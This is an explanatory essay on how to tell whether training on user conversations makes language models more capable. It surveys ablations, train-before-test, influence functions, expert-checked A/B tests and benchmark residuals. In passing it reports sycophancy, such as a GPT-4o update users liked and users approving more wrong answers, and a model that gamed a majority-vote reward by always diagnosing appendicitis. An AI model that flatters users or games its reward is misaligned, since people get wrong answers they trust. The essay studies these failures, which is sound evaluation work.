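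Training on user interactions changes which tasks are unfamiliar to a model, so testers have to change their tests too. Once a developer has trained a model on tax forms, a good score on tax forms is no longer evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar tasks, although the skill is just as real and useful.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Familiar requests and corrected mistakes can't explain some recent gains. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

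The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs checked the proof itself.

No old chat log contained this proof, because nobody had yet found it. A model that had only become more agreeable, or better at common requests, couldn't have helped produce it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude had attempted the hypothesis three months earlier and failed, though it improved a longstanding result on a related problem.

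Alpöge's involvement makes it harder to say how much of the achievement was the model's. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. That objection is much weaker against the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of them came from a single prompt.

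OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is a less useful example. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origin were already circulating among mathematicians and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

These results show that models are getting better at problems nobody had solved, but they don't show that user data is the reason. The models' scale, reinforcement learning and tools also changed. Those other causes are especially likely to matter in mathematics, where a proof checker gives a far more reliable reward than a user's thumbs-up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to carry over to anything "you can definitely test". If he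 is right, the methods will help much less directly with a lease summary that the user can't check.

Alpöge's months of guidance nevertheless illustrate what an expert user can contribute. He steered the model while using it, which is different from training it. A later model trained on such sessions might learn how to direct a long proof, but this is speculation.

### What makes transfer more or less likely

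Two further experiments, both with simulated users, suggest that models learn more from user data when their results are checked against something other than the user's opinion, or when they can try a task again.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) starts from the observation that people are more inclined to share a model's plan if it works. To imitate this, the researchers had Qwen3 4B write plans, kept only the valid ones and trained the next version on them. Within five rounds, the model's performance had more than doubled in every planning domain they tested, though planning was also what it had practised. They warn that when users do the selecting, their choices act as a hidden reward that is difficult to control.

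Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, studied assistants that work with files and get one verdict from a simulated user on each task. A verdict may show that a report is poor but not what a better one would look like, so their method has the model retry the task later in a saved copy of the files and score its new attempts using the user's verdict as a guide. This improved performance on held-out tasks more than the other methods they compared. But those tasks involved the same kinds of material and skills as the training tasks, and Tan and colleagues describe the model's general capabilities as preserved, not increased.

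The table sets out the main conditions and what each one rests on.

| Condition | Transfer is | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A checker or a known solution backs the correction | More likely | Experiment, with simulated users |
| The task is just beyond what the model can reliably do | More likely | Experiment, with tiny models and no user data |
| The developer keeps only informative conversations | More likely | Experiment, but with very small gains outside user-like tests |
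| The data covers many kinds of user and task | More likely | Argument, except on user-like tests |
| Users supply facts or expertise that the model lacks | More likely | Argument |
| Training treats one person's taste as a general rule | Less likely | Argument, with modest experimental support |
| Users rate answers before they can check them | Less likely | Experiment, with simulated customers |

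The evidence on variety among users comes from Jin and colleagues, who trained one model on conversations with 1,268 people and another on the same amount of data from ten. The first model did better, but only on the test built from WildChat conversations. Showing that variety also adds general ability would require a test on unfamiliar tasks.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of users' expert knowledge, which is the most appealing part of the case for user data. An experiment could train a model on pharmacists' corrections about some drugs and test it on questions about others. Better answers would suggest that the model had learned some pharmacology rather than just the corrected doses.

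All of these experiments also use far less data than a large company's logs contain, and that difference may matter a great deal. Suppose that, in the earlier sum, the shared lesson is only 1/200 the size of what is peculiar to each correction. With 15,000 corrections, the shared push is 75e and the peculiar parts come to about 122e, so a researcher might see no general improvement. With ten million, the shared push is 50,000e and the peculiar parts come to about 3,200e. This is only a theoretical argument, but it means that flat scores in small studies don't rule out a real gain at a company with far more conversations.

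## Tests that need the model's weights or training data

A company can directly test whether user conversations made its model more capable by training the same model twice, once with the conversations and once without, and comparing the results. This experiment is called an ablation. Outsiders usually can't run one because they have neither the conversations nor the rest of the training data. Often they can't tell whether a model was trained on the questions they test it with. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests.

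Outsiders can run more tests when a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), because anyone can then train the model further. Ai2, the institute that develops the OLMo models, also publishes its training data. It argues that this lets researchers identify which training choice changed a model's behaviour instead of guessing afterwards.

### Training twins

The two models should start from the same parameters and get the same amount of post-training. If one trains on the user data as an extra, the additional training alone might explain a gain. The other model therefore needs different data in place of the conversations, and the result depends on which data is used. In Singh and colleagues' ablation, for instance, the Arena data replaced examples that Cohere had curated. The user data would probably have looked better if it had been compared with weaker examples.

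The developer also has to keep some kinds of request out of both twins' training data. To measure transfer to spreadsheet formulas, for example, the developer has to withhold every conversation about them and then test the twins on them. Withholding single conversations isn't enough, because a model that has trained on 10,000 sales formulas needs only local generalisation to get the next one right.

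Suppose a developer sorts its logs into 40 kinds of request. It pairs kinds that the current model succeeds at about equally often, then withholds one of each pair at random. One twin trains on conversations from the remaining 20 kinds, and the other trains on the same amount of other data. These are made-up success rates for the two twins on new requests.

| | Covered kinds | Withheld kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
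| Twin without user data | 62% | 60% |
| Twin with user data | 80% | 63% |
| Difference | 18 points | 3 points |

The user data contained no requests of the withheld kinds, so the 3-point gain on them is transfer. If whatever caused it helped the covered kinds equally, the rest of their gain is specific to the requests in the data:

specific gain = (80 − 62) − (63 − 60) = 15 points

A developer who tested only the covered kinds would see an 18-point improvement and might call the model much more capable, although 15 of the 18 points were specific to those kinds.

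The subtraction makes sense only if the two groups are about equally difficult. The same improvement might take a model from 60% to 63% on one group but only from 95% to 96% on an easier one, because there are few mistakes left to fix. For this reason, the developer in the example matched the kinds by difficulty before tossing the coin.

Even a real 3-point transfer might be elicitation. The developer could investigate this by giving both twins many attempts at each question. The withheld kinds of task also came from users, so the developer should add a third group of tasks that appear nowhere in its logs to learn about general capability.

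### Chance and leaks

A gain as small as 3 points needs checking against the margin of error. Suppose both twins answer 1,000 questions of the withheld kinds. Only the twin trained on user data gets 90 of them right, and only the other twin gets another 60 right. The difference is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the first twin is probably better at such questions.

The difference may be due to chance rather than the user data. Even two models trained on identical data differ a little, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. If scores typically vary by 1.5 points between such runs (one standard deviation), the margin of error for the difference between a single pair of twins is about 4 points. Training five models of each type, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes those choices), reduces it to about 2 points.

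Leaks between the training and test data can make transfer look larger than it is. Someone who asks for a formula on Monday may ask for nearly the same one on Tuesday, so all of one person's conversations should go on the same side of the split. The practical guide *Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends splitting preference data at least by prompt or conversation. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that Kapoor and Narayanan found that items from a shared source on both sides of a split were among the most common leaks in the fields they surveyed. Splitting by date also helps, because a developer who trains on conversations up to June and tests on requests from July gets a fair idea of how the model will handle next month's users.

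Different people also send nearly identical requests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check for this problem. The check compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find identical stretches of text, then near-duplicates, and then tasks with the same meaning in different words.

The developer can also withhold too much. *GDPevo* (2026), a test of whether AI agents learn from experience, warns that if the training tasks have nothing in common with the test tasks, a lack of improvement shows only that there was nothing to transfer. It therefore spreads simple rules across five training tasks and recombines them in five test tasks. An ablation could similarly withhold contracts but include other long documents.

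Removing every example of one kind of data is difficult. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical construction. Without those sentences, accuracy in the larger of these models fell to about chance or below for three of the four constructions. It stayed high for the fourth, perhaps because the filter had missed some examples. A company sorting informal chats into kinds would probably miss some too.

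### Giving every model the same practice

Some language models have had more practice than others at the kinds of task in a test, and such practice is hard to detect or forbid. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) therefore proposes giving every model the same practice before testing it. This method, now known as train-before-test, requires the models' weights but not their original training data. The paper draws a comparison with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes everywhere took it up.

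Researchers tested 56 base models. Among models pre-trained with the same amount of computation, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to about half a point.

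To test the method, the researchers created a lead with a known cause by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After both groups had further training on practice data, the copies led by only 0.6 points on each test.

Another experiment suggests that the newer models hadn't just memorised test questions. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no lead when the researchers scored each model by the answer it gave the highest probability. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably only better at the multiple-choice format.

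Training on user data can give a model a similar head start. A developer could therefore give both twins the same practice on a withheld kind of request before testing them. If the twin trained on user data still does better, it has learned something that a little practice can't supply.

Equal practice also makes tests agree more about which models are better. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 tests. Practice raised the average Kendall's τ, a measure of how similarly two tests rank the models, from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two tests agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time on average before practice and 88% after.

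A single common factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before practice and 86% after it. This resembles the general factor in psychometrics, but the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a range that large would produce a strong common factor anyway. The increase after the models had equal practice is more informative, because it suggests that unequal familiarity with the tests had partly hidden the common factor.

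If testers adopted the method widely, it might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, competition between developers would then have one stable outcome, in which the leaderboard ranks models by their underlying quality.

### Practice from a single example

The result of train-before-test can depend heavily on the practice data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its score on MATH500 varied by over 16 points depending on the collection. Many tests have no suitable practice data.

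Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one question with a known answer. The model first attempts that question many times and is rewarded when it is right, which teaches it what the task looks like. It then writes 32 answers to each test question and is rewarded for those that match the most common final answer. If 12 is the most common, appearing in 14 of the 32 attempts, training makes it more frequent, whether or not it is right.

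Majority voting works only if the model can already do the task to some extent. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first step for one small model on a test of clinical diagnosis, the model learned to match its own majority answer by diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Its accuracy was 25%.

Since the model practises on the test's own questions, it might overfit to them even without seeing the answers. Wang and Heckel checked for this by having models practise on half of MATH500 and testing them on the other half, where they did almost equally well. Changing the single starting example moved the scores by less than a point. In one comparison, the method took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while the supervised version took 32 times as long.

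Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with variants that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published results, the variants led the base model by 27 points on average. After practice, that lead nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of them. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept an advantage. It was trained on solutions from a much stronger model, and the same kind of training raised pass@k at every k in Yue and colleagues' study.

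The size of the drop is less certain than it looks because the 27-point lead comes from scores in earlier papers. On MATH500, a smaller Llama model rose from a published score of 0.6% to 40.5% after practice, while its fine-tuned variant fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3%. The variant's apparent decline suggests that the published and post-practice scores were measured under somewhat different conditions, which could account for part of the change in the lead.

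The contrast with DeepSeek-R1-Distill is still useful when considering user data. If conversations mainly make a model familiar with what users ask, its lead over an otherwise identical model trained without them should shrink once that second model is trained on similar questions. More of the lead should remain if users supplied facts or methods that the first model lacked.

### Whether practice hides a real difference

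The objection to pass@k also applies to equal practice, since most users need a model that can already do the task when they ask.

This objection applies especially to Wang and Heckel's conclusion that many reported gains aren't differences in reasoning capability. The practice they give the models is itself reinforcement learning, much like the training that produced some of the variants. The base model may have caught up because it got similar training. If so, the variants did have an advantage before the practice, though one that was easy to acquire.

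Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary tests are still the right way to judge whether a model is ready for use. Train-before-test measures what they call a model's potential. Suppose an old model scores 50% before practice and 78% after it, while a new model scores 75% and 80%. The new model leads by 25 points for a customer who will use it as it is, but by only 2 points for a company that plans to fine-tune it.

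A developer can learn more by measuring how quickly each twin picks up a new skill. It could test both on a kind of request withheld from training, after 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 practice examples. If the twin trained on user data needed far fewer examples to reach the same score, that would count as a gain on Chollet's measure, provided the user data hadn't included other requests that use the same skill.

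### Tracing answers to training examples

An ablation treats the user data as a single block, but a developer may want to know which conversations taught the model to give a particular answer. It could remove one conversation, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed, but nobody can afford to do that millions of times. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and a question q with a given answer, the estimate is

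influence of z on q ≈ g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

g_z is the direction in which training on z pushes the model's parameters, and g_q is the direction that would make the answer to q more likely. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the training error changes in different directions. A high score means that removing z should make the answer less likely. H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

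Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of these approximations on cases where retraining had already shown which sentences mattered. For the grammatical construction that was easiest to trace, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many others mentioned only one. On one construction, a keyword search found the right sentences every time and beat all three approximations. The models were small and the researchers trained each one only once, so larger models might give different results.

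User data adds another difficulty because thousands of people make the same correction. Removing one of their conversations changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even if together they taught the model something important. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, acknowledge that influence functions may miss this kind of redundancy. To check their results, they retrained 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. Doing the same with a large model would be far too expensive.

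A training example's high influence score doesn't reliably predict what happens when a developer deletes the example or gives it more weight, either. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to find examples that affected whether four open models admitted that a question had no known answer. Deleting those examples or counting them double had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their responses changed the models' behaviour much more, and more than rewriting randomly chosen ones did, so the scores were still useful for choosing which examples to rewrite.

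Tracing has worked better for some changes in propensity. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire investigated why an OLMo model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests after training on preference data. They compared the model's internal activity when it read complying and refusing responses, then looked for preference pairs with a similar difference between the preferred and rejected response. Removing the 30,000 closest matches from the 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% without making the model worse at maths. Once they had built the tool, scoring all the pairs cost about $30.

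The same approach had much less effect on sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports only weak effects from filtering out as many as 60,000 examples. Sycophancy seems to come from many examples that each contribute a little. A general habit learned from thousands of unrelated corrections would probably be just as hard to trace.

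Tracing a behaviour back to the training that caused it is more likely to produce false leads when the model was trained by reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model to respond to one nonsense word with another, so the cause of the behaviour was known. Ranking training steps by how much they changed the model, without looking at the behaviour, found the responsible steps over four times as often as chance. This ranking matched or beat the best tracing method in two of three training runs. Attempts to identify the individual responses responsible gave different results from run to run. A developer such as Cursor, which trains on live users by reinforcement learning, would need to repeat any tracing several times and compare the results with a simple ranking of this kind.

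### Recall and general procedures

Tracing can also give some idea of whether a model recalls an answer or works it out. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It estimated how much each of five million pre-training documents influenced the models' responses to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems.

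The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to maths problems almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the five million documents. A document that influenced a model's response to one maths problem tended to influence its responses to others of the same type. For problems about the slope of a line, influential documents included code or formulas for calculating slopes. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from these documents rather than retrieving answers.

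Sindlinger and colleagues' results call for caution, since influence functions can miss the documents that state an answer. But missed documents can't easily explain why the same method found the answers to factual questions so much more often. A more important limit is that the shared influence was between problems of one type, such as two slope calculations, so it doesn't show that the models could apply a method to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

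A model can recall a fact in one kind of question but not in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), an interpretability study, tracked when a model became able to use facts in different question formats. Once the model could use a fact in one format, it could also use it in multiple-choice questions by the expected point in training 72.3% of the time, but in sentence completion only 31.9% of the time. If models learn facts from user conversations in a similar way, a model might learn a pharmacist's correction and still fail to use it when someone asks in a different way.

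Researchers can also inspect preference data before they train on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla et al., 2026) uses interpretability to describe what such data would teach a model. Ai2 says the approach can predict which behaviours training will strengthen or suppress. A developer could use it to find out whether its users' votes reward flattery. Predicting whether a set of conversations will make a model better at unfamiliar problems is much harder, and none of these studies traced a general ability back to real users' conversations.

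### Checking correctness in an A/B test

Companies already run A/B tests on their users, but these usually measure what people liked or kept. OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, found that users seemed to like it. A developer can also measure correctness by having experts check a random sample of answers from each version. The experts shouldn't know which version produced an answer or whether the user approved of it. They also need enough time and material to check each answer properly, which for a lease summary means reading the lease.

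In a hypothetical test, experts check 1,000 answers from each version. An answer counts as approved if the user gave it a thumbs-up or carried on without complaining.

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and approved | 530 | 550 |
| Correct but not approved | 110 | 100 |
| Wrong but approved | 170 | 220 |
| Wrong and not approved | 190 | 130 |

Approval rises from 70% to 77%, but correctness rises only from 64% to 65%. Of the 70 additional approvals, 50 are for wrong answers, which a developer who measured only approval would not see. Users approve 47% of the old version's wrong answers and 63% of the new version's, an increase similar to the rise in false positives that Wen and colleagues measured.

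The sample is large enough to show that users now accept more wrong answers, but too small to establish the 1-point gain in correctness, which has a margin of error of about 4 points. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take nearly 18,000 answers per version. At 15 minutes each, even the original 2,000 answers would take 500 hours of expert time.

Users may also ask harder questions of a version that seems smarter, which would make it look less accurate than it is. The developer can avoid this by having both versions answer the same sample of requests outside the live test. It should also sample extra requests of rare kinds, then weight the results by how often each kind occurs. Otherwise, the experts will spend nearly all their time on common requests.

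### Comparing the tests

The costs for train-before-test come from Wang and Heckel's comparison on one small model.

| Test | What it separates | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation with withheld kinds | Gains specific to users' requests from gains that transfer | Several post-training runs | The result depends on what replaces the user data and on how completely the developer withholds each kind |
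| Train-before-test, supervised | Familiarity with a task from potential after practice | 32 times an ordinary test | Scores depend on the practice data, and practice hides differences in readiness |
| Train-before-test, reinforcement learning | Familiarity with a task from potential after practice | 6.6 times an ordinary test | Majority votes are unreliable for tasks such as coding, and practice hides differences in readiness |
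| Tracing answers to training examples | The effect of particular examples from that of the rest of the data | From about $30 with a ready-made tool to nearly the cost of pre-training for one question | It can miss causes spread over many examples, and only retraining can confirm the result |
| A/B test with expert checks | Approval from correctness | Hundreds of hours of expert time | It covers only what users ask |

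## Tests that need only the model's answers

Most people who want to know whether a new model is more capable can only test it through an account with the company that made it, by asking questions and marking the answers. With some care, they can tell whether one version does better than another on unfamiliar tasks, but they can rarely tell whether training on user data caused the difference.

### Keeping the product the same

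A company can improve its chatbot without changing the model's weights. It can add web search, which is how Perplexity's Sonar Pro found the answer to the car wash question. It can give the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations, rewrite the system prompt, or let the model reason for longer. A tester comparing two versions of a model therefore has to turn off search, memory and other tools, and use the same prompts and reasoning setting for both.

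The API is better for this than the chatbot, because it usually offers versions with dates in their names, while the company can replace the model behind a chatbot at any time. Old versions eventually disappear from the API too, so anyone who wants to compare this year's model with next year's should ask this year's model the questions now and save the answers.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the settings can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark tests models on small, unfamiliar games. The foundation's software discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised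 old material instead of dropping it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

Both runs used the same weights. If a company made this change to its chatbot overnight, the model would seem much smarter to users the next day.

Reasoning settings can have an equally large effect. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a later OpenAI model scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 62.7% with the maximum, using the same software. It scored 35.2% with reasoning off, so more reasoning doesn't always help.

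Users change too. After a year with a chatbot, the shop owner might have learned to paste in her column names and say that she wants all twelve months. She would then get better formulas, and she might credit the new model. If she has kept her old prompts, she can separate the effect of her prompting from the effect of the new model by giving her old and new prompts to both versions.

| | Last year's prompts | This year's prompts |
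| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 50% | 64% |
| New version | 55% | 70% |

In her experience, success has risen from 50% to 70%. Of those 20 percentage points, 5 or 6 come from the new version and the rest from her better prompts. This test works only with prompts that make sense on their own, since later messages in a conversation depend on what the old model replied.

### Fresh and private questions

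Questions written after a model's training ended rule out the simplest kind of false gain, because the model can't have memorised their answers. Unpublished questions do much the same for as long as they stay private. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports top scores on its puzzles only for sets that it hasn't released to the public.

Anyone with expertise can write a test like this. An accountant, for example, could turn last week's cases into a hundred questions. If a model gets 60 of them right, the margin of error is about 10 points, so a test of this size will detect a large improvement but not a small one.

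A lower score on fresh questions doesn't prove that the model had seen the old ones, because the fresh questions may be harder. A model older than the public test can serve as a control. Say a new model scores 85% on a public test from 2024 and 70% on a fresh one, while a model from 2023 scores 60% and 57%. The 2023 model can't have trained on the 2024 test, so the fresh questions are probably about 3 points harder. The other 12 points of the new model's drop probably come from training on the public questions or similar ones.

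A new request can still be for a familiar kind of task, such as writing a sales formula. ARC Prize faced a similar problem when it came to suspect that models had practised on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its own. Keeping the test puzzles private was no longer enough, and *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that private tests will have to differ in kind from any published examples.

The same paper describes how its designers check that two games are different enough. They count the games as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, two games are too similar if their separate solutions are 400 lines each and a single 400-line program solves both. A tester who writes office tasks could use a looser version of this check, such as asking whether one page of instructions would get a new employee through both tasks.

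### Changing the numbers in a problem

Another test is to take a problem the model can solve and change details that shouldn't matter. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues did this with a very simple puzzle in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026). Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

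The researchers made four equally hard variations of the problem by changing N and M, keeping both at 7 or below. GPT-4 got one variation right almost every time and another almost never, over 60 attempts at each. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did better on average, but their accuracy still varied a lot.

Nezhurina and colleagues also gave the models control problems with the same opening but a different question, such as how many girls there are in total. That question has the same answer, M + 1, and requires the same addition. The models reliably solved every variation of these problems, so they could read the numbers and do the arithmetic. On the original problem, they seem to have had difficulty seeing that Alice is one of her brother's sisters, and to have managed it with some numbers but not others.

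These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well solve the puzzle easily. The method is still useful if the tester runs each variation enough times. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of four variations and tries each one 30 times, its best and worst scores will differ by about 19 percentage points on average through luck alone. The gap for GPT-4 was much larger.

A real drop in score on some variations shows that the model doesn't apply one method consistently, and that its score on the original overstates how well it handles problems of that kind. It doesn't show that the model memorised the original, because the model may instead have learned a shortcut that works for certain numbers. Nor does it show that the model can't solve the problem at all, since it may succeed with another prompt or a longer chain of reasoning.

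To check whether the problem had leaked into training data, Nezhurina and colleagues compared versions of it from before and after a model's release. They found signs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an advantage on the older versions. This is better evidence of exposure than a drop in accuracy when the problem's numbers are changed, but it isn't conclusive because the newer versions are also worded differently.

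Doing well on every variation is also weak evidence that a model has become more capable. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on problems of this type, it went from almost no correct answers to strong results across the variations. It had learned the template, which is local generalisation. A developer who trained on thousands of users' versions of the same request could get the same result, and the model would then pass an outsider's test that changed only the numbers.

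The tester should therefore also change the template. Nezhurina and colleagues replaced the brothers and sisters with male and female friends, and wrote harder problems about cousins and colleagues. The tester can also change one fact so that the right answer reverses, as in the gift card question. As the changes move further from what users ask, a good score becomes stronger evidence of general capability, but it also becomes harder to be sure that the new problem is no more difficult than the old one.

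### Predicting one score from the others

Testers can look for narrow gains without writing any questions, because hundreds of test scores are already public. A model that has improved only at what users ask should do better on tests that resemble user requests than its other scores would predict.

Making that prediction requires a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 tests. Several of them work at the research group Epoch AI, which uses the method for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula is

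score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. A program adjusts every C, D and α until the predicted scores fit the published ones as closely as possible. Only about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs had a score, but they overlapped enough for the method to compare two models that never took the same test. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

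The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. In an invented example, a developer trains a new version of a model on user data. A tester estimates C from a range of tests that don't resemble users' requests, and gets 2.0 for the old version and 2.1 for the new one. The tester then predicts both versions' scores on two more tests, one of typical user requests (D = 1.9) and one of unfamiliar puzzles (D = 2.4), both with α = 4. The new version's predicted score on the user requests is σ(4 × (2.1 − 1.9)), or 69%.

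| | Predicted | Actual | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version, user requests | 60% | 61% | +1 |
| New version, user requests | 69% | 84% | +15 |
| Old version, unfamiliar puzzles | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| New version, unfamiliar puzzles | 23% | 22% | −1 |

The score on user requests rose by 23 points. The small rise in capability accounts for 9 of them, and the other 14 do not appear in any other score. An outsider who saw this pattern would have good reason to suspect a narrow gain.

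The tester left the user-like test out when estimating C, the model's capability. Including its high score would have raised the estimate and therefore the prediction, which would have hidden part of the residual.

A single 15-point residual could still be luck. Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on the tests with the most data, and 71% on a larger group of tests. If models' scores on a test typically vary by 20 points (one standard deviation), even the better fit leaves a typical error of nearly 9 points. About 4% of models would then beat their predictions by at least 15 points by chance. A tester should decide in advance which tests count as user-like, and take the pattern seriously only if it appears on several of them.

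Ho and colleagues found some examples of specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that mix text and images.

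"Weak" seems the right word for this evidence, and it is even weaker as evidence about the effect of user data. Anthropic could have gained a coding advantage from programmers' conversations, automatically checked exercises, or the code in its pre-training data, and the residual would look the same. Some of the published scores also come from testing different models with different software, which can produce a residual by itself.

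### Why models' scores rise together

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities, but one number can capture much of the variation in test scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used tests and found that one common factor explained 75% of the variation. Each test's correlation with that factor was above 0.76, so the factor accounted for at least 58% of the variation on every test.

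They take this as a sign that many tests measure the same thing. If so, a developer who announces gains on ten of them has far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. They also found that a test can be useful without following the common factor. Scores on their picture puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of standard tests, but a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, the second of ARC Prize's puzzle tests. The second correlation is based on only six models, so it is weak evidence.

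The common factor may not be general capability, and something that raises a model's score on one test may not raise its scores on the others. Among children of different ages, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller.

Size may affect language models' test scores much as age affects people's. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the common factor in those scores often just reflects the number of parameters, since larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. One round of post-training leaves a model's size unchanged, and it need not affect the model's abilities in the same proportions as adding parameters would.

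In Singh and colleagues' experiment, for example, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard but did not improve its MMLU score, although more capable models usually do better on both kinds of test.

Kearns proposes a statistical model that separates AI models' size, capabilities and test scores. Size influences capabilities, which influence scores, but each test also has its own errors, for instance from leaked questions or wrong answers in the marking key. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, this approach removed a dominant factor that had apparently been a proxy for size. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis better than a method that ignored measurement error. But companies often keep the size of their commercial models secret, so outsiders can't easily apply this approach to the models most people use.

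A narrow gain can also raise a capability index. If an index were the average of ten test scores, and training on user data raised three of them by 10 points each, the index would rise by 3 points even if the other seven didn't change. Epoch's formula is more complicated than an average, but a narrow gain can raise its estimate of C too. To judge general capability, it helps to look at which scores moved as well as at the total.

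### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is one of the best available tests of unfamiliar tasks, partly because its games look nothing like what people normally ask a chatbot. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or select a cell, and must work out even the aim of the game. The designers avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so broad knowledge of the world helps little. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

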